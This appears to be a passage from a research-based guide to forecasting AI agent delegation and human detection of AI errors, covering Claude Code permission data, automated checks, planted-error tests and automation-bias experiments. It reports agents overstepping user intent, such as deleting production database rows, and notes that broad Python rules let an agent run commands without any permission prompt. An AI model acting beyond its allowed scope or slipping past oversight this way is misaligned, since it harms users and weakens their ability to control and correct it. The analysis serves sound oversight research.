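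The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect who keeps using the product. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. But some people do become less careful with permission requests over time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and about a third of those who answered questions about permission requests said they had.

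The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length in three months. One turn in 1,000 lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase was gradual, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Most turns stayed short, with a median of about 45 seconds.

Despite this trend, the longest turns had become somewhat shorter by mid-February. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers changed the mix of sessions. People returning from holiday may also have moved from ambitious hobby projects back to narrower work tasks. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected the longest turns to reach about six hours by October 2026.

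### Whether people give agents too little freedom

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more freedom than people give them. The smooth rise in the longest turns supports this conclusion because it suggests that users were giving more freedom to models that could already have handled it. Further evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, who stepped in an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

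Anthropic also compares its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. Turn length measures how long the agent runs, and an agent may finish five hours of human work in much less time. A 50% success rate is too low for most people to accept the result unchecked. Errors in METR's tests have no real consequences, whereas a user may limit what she delegates because an error would do serious harm.

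The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI makes similar claims about unused capability, as does Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. These companies earn more when customers delegate more, which is a reason to seek evidence from other sources.

The study covers only one company's models, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions by agents that customers had built. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Developers can test code before they release it, which makes coding easier to delegate. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

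Outside Claude Code, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Across all tasks, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If most errors are easy to undo, giving an agent more freedom may be sensible, but we can learn little from this average about the agents that can do the most damage.

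If the overhang exists, people could give agents much more freedom without any improvement in the models. A forecaster who tracks only new models would then miss most of the change.

### What permission records show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts that users reject has fallen from 7% to 3%.

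The checking formula helps explain why users reject so few commands but 39% of the agent's plans. Suppose 30% of plans would waste $20 of a developer's time, and reading a plan takes $2 of her time and catches 90% of the bad ones. Reading saves her an average of $5.40 per plan, which is more than the $2 it takes, so she reads them. She has less reason to check commands, because dangerous ones are rare and may mostly harm other people.

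Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule by June that lets some shell commands run without asking. This share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general programming tool such as Python.
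- 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

A rule that allows every Python command is nearly as broad as one that allows everything, because the agent can write a script that deletes a folder or uploads a file and then run it with Python without triggering a permission prompt.

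These settings are hard to reconcile with the limits practitioners describe. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 23.4% said they would never let it delete files. Yet a Python rule can give an agent access to any file the user can open, unless something else restricts it. The settings and the survey answers come from different samples, so we can't tell whether individual people are contradicting themselves. Some may run their agents in isolated environments, where a broad rule is less dangerous, and others may not realise how much the rule allows.

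Almost half of respondents (47.7%) believed they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three quarters paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could write standing rules, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. They then approved most of the actions in which it overreached, so their authority was only formal.

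Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for users who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Auto-approval played a part in 80 cases and uninformative prompts in 31. A prompt may ask to run a setup script without showing what the script does, so the user has to open the file to find out. The reports don't show how often auto-approval leads to damage, because nobody knows how many auto-approved sessions caused no damage.

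### How defaults change delegation

In August 2026, Claude Code began using an automated check by default. The check approves or blocks most actions without asking the user, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user decides. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would soon have the same default.

A change like this can affect delegation faster than any trend in users' habits. The share of auto-approved sessions rose from 20% to 40% over hundreds of sessions, and some of that rise may have come from differences between users. The new default took effect on a single day for everyone it covered. It also made the growth in permission rules much less relevant. Extending that trend would have put their share at about 60% by late August, but the automated check ignores the broadest rules.

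Employers can have the same effect. According to Anthropic, Garner Health used its central settings to make the automated check the default for all 550 employees. A forecaster studying that company would learn more by asking the administrator than by surveying the staff.

Vendors have also chosen different defaults. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared products before Anthropic's change. Claude Code's default mode asked about every action. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode let the agent act freely inside a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer) and asked only when it tried to go outside. A developer could therefore give one agent much more freedom than another even if her attitude to both was the same.

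Defaults affect behavior less when people still have to act themselves. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) asked 73 students to complete 16 tasks in a web application. One group could use an AI assistant if they wanted, and another was told to use it as much as possible. The instruction increased use only modestly, and some students in that group hardly used the assistant. The researchers conclude that a default wouldn't produce uniform use either. That may be true of a default that only suggests an assistant, but a default that removes a prompt is different because the user has to act to get the prompt back.

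The danger of the new default depends on what it replaces. In Anthropic's planted-error test, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. But an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

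Automated checks will probably spread anyway, because companies can add agents much faster than they can add people to supervise them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this gap will shrink the share of agents' work that people can verify. It also warns that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks, so undetected errors increase while the share of work that appears verified stays stable.

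### Employer mandates and unapproved use

Evidence from outside software mostly covers whether people use AI at all, but it also shows how they respond to employers' rules. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that gave its office, sales and research staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine those who repeatedly fell short.

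By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once, so the mandate seems to have worked for many people, but the rest had never tried it despite the threat of a fine. Those who complied rarely did much more than required. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged at the end of the month, and 31% of queries were off-task or exact repeats of the employee's own earlier queries.

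The company lowered the target to 100 in July, but its branches made the change at different times, which let Gong's team compare them. Employees with the lower target submitted about 29 fewer queries a month, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Useful queries showed no clear change. Sales per salesperson rose by about 7%, although the data came from only eight branches and the standard error implies a range from roughly 1% to 13%. A forecaster who used total queries to measure delegation would have badly misjudged the mandate's effect.

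Rules against AI also have limited effect. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports figures from a 47-country survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. About 70% used free public tools, and 42% used tools from their employer. In the same survey, 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The share who broke the rules was 56% in China, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), and 44% in Australia.

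People who hide their AI use don't appear in an employer's software records, so a forecast based on those records will be too low. The checking formula also applies to them, because an employee who pastes customer data into a free chatbot saves her own time while her employer and the customers bear most of the risk. A ban changes her behaviour only if she expects the employer to find out and punish her.

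### Experiments on what people delegate

In the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, students had to create, read, update or delete records. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often students handed over risky and less risky tasks, though they had expected students to hand over fewer of the risky ones. Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per update task. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use. This fits the St. Louis Fed's finding that some workers use AI for much of their job while others with the same tasks hardly use it.

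But the experiment is weak evidence of how people delegate when mistakes have real consequences. The records belonged to a test application, so a wrong deletion did the students almost no harm. With L close to zero, they had no reason under the formula to treat deletion differently. The number of messages is also a crude measure, because someone may delegate a deletion and then check it carefully.

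*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about everyday and work tasks, and found that how much they said they would delegate depended heavily on the task. They wanted more automation if they trusted the AI, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money, and less if they feared losing personal fulfilment. Many were happy for an AI to do much of a task as long as a person kept oversight or the final decision. The permission records suggest that many people with that oversight would approve nearly everything.

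A trivia tournament gives better evidence of what people do when mistakes have consequences. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, put 23 experienced players in teams with AI systems that could answer questions without asking anyone. A team that answered wrongly could lose points and be barred from answering that question again. Teams could mute an AI between questions, so leaving it on was a form of delegation.

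The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams were also more willing to mute an AI on topics where AI systems did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout. But when teams muted an AI, they did so later than the best possible moment 73% of the time, often after it had lost them points.

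The players got quick feedback because the AIs were wrong in about 29% of their attempts. If a coding agent makes one serious error in 10,000 commands, its user may get no warning before the first disaster. If users also judge agents by recent performance, they will usually give such an agent more freedom until something goes wrong. A forecaster should then expect freedom to rise gradually, with occasional sharp falls after accidents.

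### Steps for forecasting delegation

1. **Define the task.** Specify what the agent may do without asking, and whether the forecast counts users, sessions or actions. Forecast reading files separately from deleting them. A forecast about human approval should also state whether it counts every click or only approvals in which the person read the request.

2. **Estimate the stakes to the user.** Separate what she would lose from what her employer, customers and others would lose. A freelancer working on her only copy of a project has more reason to check than an employee whose company keeps backups, even if the damage to the files would be the same.

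3. **Measure the cost of checking.** Time several people doing a proper check, since clicking "approve" takes much less time. A very high cost can either stop people from delegating or lead them to delegate without checking. Suppose writing a contract takes $400 of a lawyer's time, properly checking one written by AI takes just as much, and 5% of AI contracts contain a serious error. Delegating and then checking saves her nothing. If an error would cost her $20,000, delegating without a check has an expected loss of $1,000, so she does better to write the contract herself. If it would cost her $2,000, the expected loss is only $100, and delegating without a check is her cheapest option.

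4. **Find out the default.** Look up the vendor's current setting, any changes it has announced and whether the employer has fixed a setting of its own. Then estimate how many people will keep the default and how likely it is to change before the forecast's date.

5. **Adjust for experience.** Estimate the shares of new and experienced users on the date in question. If half of all sessions come from new users who auto-approve 20% of the time, and half from experienced users who auto-approve 40% of the time, the overall rate is 30%. If newcomers then double the number of sessions, it falls to 25%, even though nobody has become more cautious.

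If the default might change, it's better to make a separate forecast for each case. Suppose the forecaster in the last step thinks there is a 40% chance that the vendor will make auto-approval the default. She expects 80% of sessions to use it if the vendor does and 25% if the vendor doesn't. The probability-weighted average is 47%, but neither scenario is likely to produce a figure near that. She should give a range for each scenario and the probability of the change, then drop the scenario that no longer applies once the vendor announces its decision.

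## Estimating how often people will miss an AI system's errors

Someone usually has to check part of an agent's work, however much freedom the agent has, and the harm depends on how many errors that person misses. In experiments with deliberately wrong AI output, the share of errors that people missed ranged from 18% to about 95%. Differences in the people, the errors and the working conditions seem to explain much of that range, so a forecaster who accounts for them can make a better estimate than the average.

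### Why people check reliable systems less

People have limited attention and tend to direct it where they expect to find something. An operator who checks a reliable system a hundred times and finds nothing wrong learns that checking rarely reveals a problem, and shifts her attention to work that needs it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review traced both complacency and automation bias to this allocation of attention, according to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions in which people are least likely to catch an error: the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is ending.

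People who do check for errors are also more likely to miss them when they are rare. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that readers of scans miss a larger share of disease as it becomes rarer. He says that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have disease.

People who check an automated system's work can still miss its errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes experiments in which participants opened information that showed the automation was wrong and made the error anyway. So a log showing that a reviewer opened a file doesn't prove that she would have caught an error in it.

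The same paper warns that more accurate automation leaves clinicians less able to catch its remaining failures. Fewer errors may still get through overall, but that helps little if those that do are the most damaging.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants whose maths scores were above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew every applicant's score. He randomly gave each recruiter an AI that was almost always right, one right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

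| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the better one. Their decisions were only one percentage point better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also did better on a ten-point scale that counted their confidence as well, but that difference was only just statistically significant.

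Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. He also notes that Dell'Acqua said in the instructions that the better AI had performed "very well" and the worse one "well", so the wording may have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy figures did.

Dell’Acqua didn't report detection rates, but his averages allow a rough estimate. A recruiter decides correctly when she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. Subtracting the share of advice she follows cancels out the right advice she followed, which gives:

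errors caught = (correct decisions − advice followed + AI errors) / 2

For every 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% AI caught (74.4 − 73.9 + 15) / 2, or about 7.8 of its 15 errors (52%). Recruiters with the 75% AI caught about 23.7 of its 25 errors (95%). The 95% figure is hard to believe for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, and the AIs' accuracy is approximate, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. By the same arithmetic, the recruiters with the 75% AI, who were more suspicious, also rejected about 31% of its right advice, compared with 22% in the other group. This may be why the two groups' overall accuracy was so similar.

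### Doctors with wrong advice

A 2012 systematic review of the early evidence from medicine, by Goddard and colleagues, found that advice turned right answers into wrong ones at rates of 6% to 11%, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites a later analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%.

Rates like 6% to 11% can be low even when over-reliance is high, because they are shares of all cases, not just those where the AI is wrong. Suppose a doctor sees 100 cases and the AI is wrong in 20 of them. Alone, she would have got 12 of the 20 right, but the AI's advice changes her mind on 7. She also accepts the AI's answer in 6 of the 8 cases she would have got wrong anyway. The advice has turned a right answer into a wrong one in 7% of all cases, but she has accepted 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers,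 so her over-reliance is 65%.

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more professional experience or had been confident in their unaided estimates.

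Experience also helped in a mammography experiment, though the error rates were far worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The ratings used BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings on mammograms. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
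|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't transfer directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated and was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Diagnostic Imaging reported that nobody read the mammograms without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

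*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people read screening cases with and without a commercial AI. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then read them again with the AI six weeks later. With the AI, their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that it missed fell from 71% to 39%. They did better with the AI on the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, where specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

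In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane thinks the study's eye-tracking data show that this happened because readers looked less closely when the AI reassured them. But on the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a difference that seems too small to explain losing almost half of the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. A narrower search also isn't always harmful. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a study by Gommers' team in which readers with AI looked at less of the breast and became more accurate.

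The study by Taib's team was a pilot, the AI reading always came second, and two thirds of the cases were cancers, so the drop in ordinary screening could be quite different. Other medical studies found fewer mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that readers in Milan followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong atrial fibrillation diagnoses that software made from heart tracings.

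### Errors that are easy or hard to catch

How often people miss an AI system's errors can depend more on the kind of error than on the kind of reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot, even though those rules were on the screen.

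Half of the participants had to enter the correct number whenever they rejected a number. This group missed more errors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that people correct AI less when correction takes effort. The effect was small, and overall accuracy didn't fall, because these participants also rejected fewer correct numbers.

Other results were less expected. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three figures all correct or all incorrect. The safety report says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, but three examples may be too few to have that effect.

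Beck and colleagues found that people who liked AI missed more errors, but this is a correlation, so another difference between the participants could explain it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) didn't find the same pattern when it tested people from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public on an identification task. The West Point group followed wrong AI advice less often, but beliefs about AI didn't significantly predict who followed the wrong advice.

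### Experiments with chatbots

People using chatbots accept most of the wrong answers they get. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of asking an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others, at random. Among the 359 participants in the first experiment, those who consulted the assistant followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Across all three experiments, participants accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers, according to the figures in Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

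Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines as uncritically accepting an AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning. But 79.8% overstates the damage the assistant did. People who had the assistant were 15 percentage points less accurate than people without it when it was wrong, and 25 points more accurate when it was right. The 15-point drop is much smaller than 79.8%, presumably because some participants didn't consult the assistant and others would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

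Another of the experiments gave half of its 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, while the other half rejected 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The experiment changed pay and feedback together, so we can't tell which one helped. That matters because an employer can easily raise the stakes for people who review an agent's work, but can rarely tell them immediately when they miss an error.

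People can look up the answers to factual questions, which they can't do with puzzles. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly, and a button for searching the web. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199, 82 checked ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and people were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who visited more websites didn't get more answers right, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style.

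An average detection rate can hide this kind of split. If a company picked three reviewers at random from that group, there would be a 68% chance that at least one never checked a website.

There is less evidence from real work with language models. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of other physicians, which suggests that they weren't simply copying the chatbot. The trial didn't use planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often physicians catch them.

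### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

The planted-error test that Anthropic published in August 2026 is much closer to the work of supervising an agent. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

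The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the automated check from Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, with no decline over a session.

The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

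| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's. The commands that the check misses may also be harder for people to recognise. Adding a typical tester after the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

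The test probably made the testers look worse than working developers because they weren't in their own codebases, so a bad command couldn't harm their own work. But it probably also made them look better, because they knew that someone was evaluating them, the commands were clearly dangerous, and a developer at work may go years without seeing such a command. It's hard to say which effects are larger.

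Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results would look the same whether everyone catches about one such command in seven or a seventh of people catch nearly all of them. The fall from 17% to 5% also calls for some caution, because Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to plant the command. If the timing wasn't random, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

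The comparison with the automated check leaves out false alarms, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check rejected safe commands in the experiment. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made that product the default. These problems don't make a gap of 75 percentage points likely to disappear, but an independent repeat on real projects would give forecasters a much better starting figure.

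### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as the deletion of rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

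These sessions involved real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had better backups, safer tasks or more experience. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. Seriously harmful sessions would then make up 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes were equally safe.

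The gap appeared at every level of severity, which is some evidence that it's real. But a forecaster can't use it to work out what share of dangerous actions users caught, because that would require knowing how many the agent attempted.

### Why an approval rate isn't a detection rate

The approval rate in a software log depends on three quantities:

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

- p is the share of actions that are dangerous.
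- f is the share of safe actions that the person rejects.
- d is the detection rate.

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99% of them. Someone who never reads anything approves 100%. For people who also reject 3% of safe actions, the detection rate makes just as little difference:

| Reviewer | Safe actions rejected | Detection rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
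| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Never reads | 0% | 0% | 100.00% |
| Picky and catches everything | 3% | 100% | 96.99% |
| Picky and catches little | 3% | 13.6% | 97.00% |

Claude Code users' approval rate of 97% fits either of the last two rows. At that rate, users reject 300 of every 10,000 commands. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, at most one of those 300 rejections stops a dangerous command, so most rejections have other causes, such as disagreement with the agent's approach. A rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become careless or that the agent had become better at proposing what they wanted.

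Planted errors avoid this ambiguity and are much quicker to collect than real ones. Measuring a detection rate of about 15% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 200 dangerous commands. At a rate of one dangerous command in 10,000, a company would have to search two million commands from ordinary use to find 200.

### From a laboratory rate to a field estimate

When nobody has run such a test on the system in question, a forecaster can start from the closest experiment and adjust it. It's easiest to adjust the odds, meaning the chance of catching an error divided by the chance of missing it, because the result then always stays between 0% and 100%. The experiments above give a rough idea of how large the adjustments might be:

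| Change in conditions | Change in detection rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| From inexperienced to very experienced radiologists | 19.8% to 45.5% | 3.4 |
| Pay and instant feedback for puzzle solvers | 20% to 42% | 2.9 |
| A small bonus for the best data checkers | No clear change | About 1 |
| From early in a coding session to after 50 prompts | 17% to 5% | 0.26 |
| From digit slips to errors about reporting rules | 82% to 31% | 0.1 |

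For example, a forecast for engineers who approve an agent's commands on their company's live systems would naturally start from Anthropic's 13.6%, or odds of about 0.157. Each range below is partly a judgement.

**Error frequency.** The testers encountered a dangerous command within one session, while the engineers might encounter one in 10,000 commands. Wolfe's point about rare disease suggests that the engineers will catch a smaller share, but no experiment has measured detection of errors this rare. Multiplying the share caught by between 0.3 and 1 seems reasonable.

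**Stakes.** The engineers have something to lose. Pay and feedback roughly tripled the odds in the puzzle experiment, while the bonus for data checkers had no effect, so the multiplier for stakes ranges from 1 to 3. *Check the box!* cites studies in which making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias in flight simulators. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce it, so two reviewers may not catch far more errors than one.

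**Expertise.** The engineers know their own systems, but the testers were professionals too. That suggests 1 to 2, which is less than the difference between new and veteran radiologists.

The 13.6% catch rate already averages over short and long sessions. Engineers who approve a hundred prompts a day will probably be closer to the 5% that testers caught late in a session, so the multiplier for time ranges from 0.4 to 1.

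**Ease of checking.** Many dangerous commands, such as ones that run an unseen script, are less obvious than the planted ones. Data checkers' odds of catching an error fell by a factor of ten when the errors required understanding the rules. Some real commands will be just as obvious as the planted ones, though, so 0.3 to 1 is a reasonable range. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations from the AI reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, but this is hard to do with a stream of commands.

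Taking the lowest value of every range gives a detection rate of 0.6%, and taking the highest gives 49%. The five true multipliers are unlikely to all be near the same end of their ranges. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true multiplier and the five are independent, the forecaster can combine them on a logarithmic scale. The sum of the midpoints gives the central estimate, and the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths gives the half-width of the combined range. Converted back to percentages, the central estimate is about 7%, with an 80% range from 2% to 19%.

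The factors probably aren't independent, because rare errors and long sessions both reduce attention. A careful forecaster would therefore widen the range to perhaps 1% to 25%. If the agent runs a million commands a year and 100 are dangerous, the engineers would stop between 1 and 25 of them and let the other 75 to 99 run.

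## When people reject good AI advice, and what decides the direction

The experiments on missed errors mostly gave people wrong advice and counted how many took it. Other studies gave people good advice and found that they used too little of it. A forecaster who expects people to misjudge how much to rely on an AI system may therefore not know whether they will rely on it too much or too little.

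Suppose a person answers a yes/no question before seeing the AI's answer. If the two answers differ, exactly one is right, and she can go wrong in two ways. She can keep a wrong answer when the AI is right, which we can call a missed gain. Or she can give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, a harmful switch. As shares of all disagreements:

missed gains − harmful switches = q − s

- q is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right.
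- s is the share in which she switches to the AI's answer.

Switches to a right answer count equally towards q and s, so they cancel out. For example, the AI might be right in 70 of 100 disagreements, and she might switch to its answer in 40, of which 32 are right. She then has 38 missed gains, and 8 harmful switches among the AI's 30 wrong answers, so on balance she relies on it too little.

Whether people switch to the AI's answer too rarely or too often depends on the AI as much as on the person. If the AI had been right in only 20 of the disagreements, switching in 40 would have been too often. This probably explains some of the conflict between studies, because planting errors lowers the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, while testing an algorithm that beats people raises it.

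### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found, in five studies with nearly 2,400 people, that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by airline passengers. They chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, which in most of the studies were their own. Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed, some saw how the human had performed, and others saw both or neither.

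The model was more accurate than people in every study, with people's errors 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This held even for those who had also seen the human's results, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one.

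Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In the largest study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. But seeing errors didn't always have a large effect. Among people in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen its results and 55% if they had.

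*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) appears to show the opposite. All participants received identical advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When guessing someone's weight from a photograph, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. The gap was similar when participants predicted song rankings and romantic attraction.

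Logg's team also asked 119 researchers, recruited partly through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision-making, to predict the result for romantic attraction. The researchers expected participants to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave the algorithm's advice about 12 points more.

The two papers are consistent, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. People in Dietvorst's studies who hadn't seen any mistakes either preferred the model or were indifferent. People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use too little of it. In another experiment, Logg's team told participants that the algorithm's advice was based on estimates from 314 people. Participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted the advice almost completely, but they moved only 34% of the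 way towards it.

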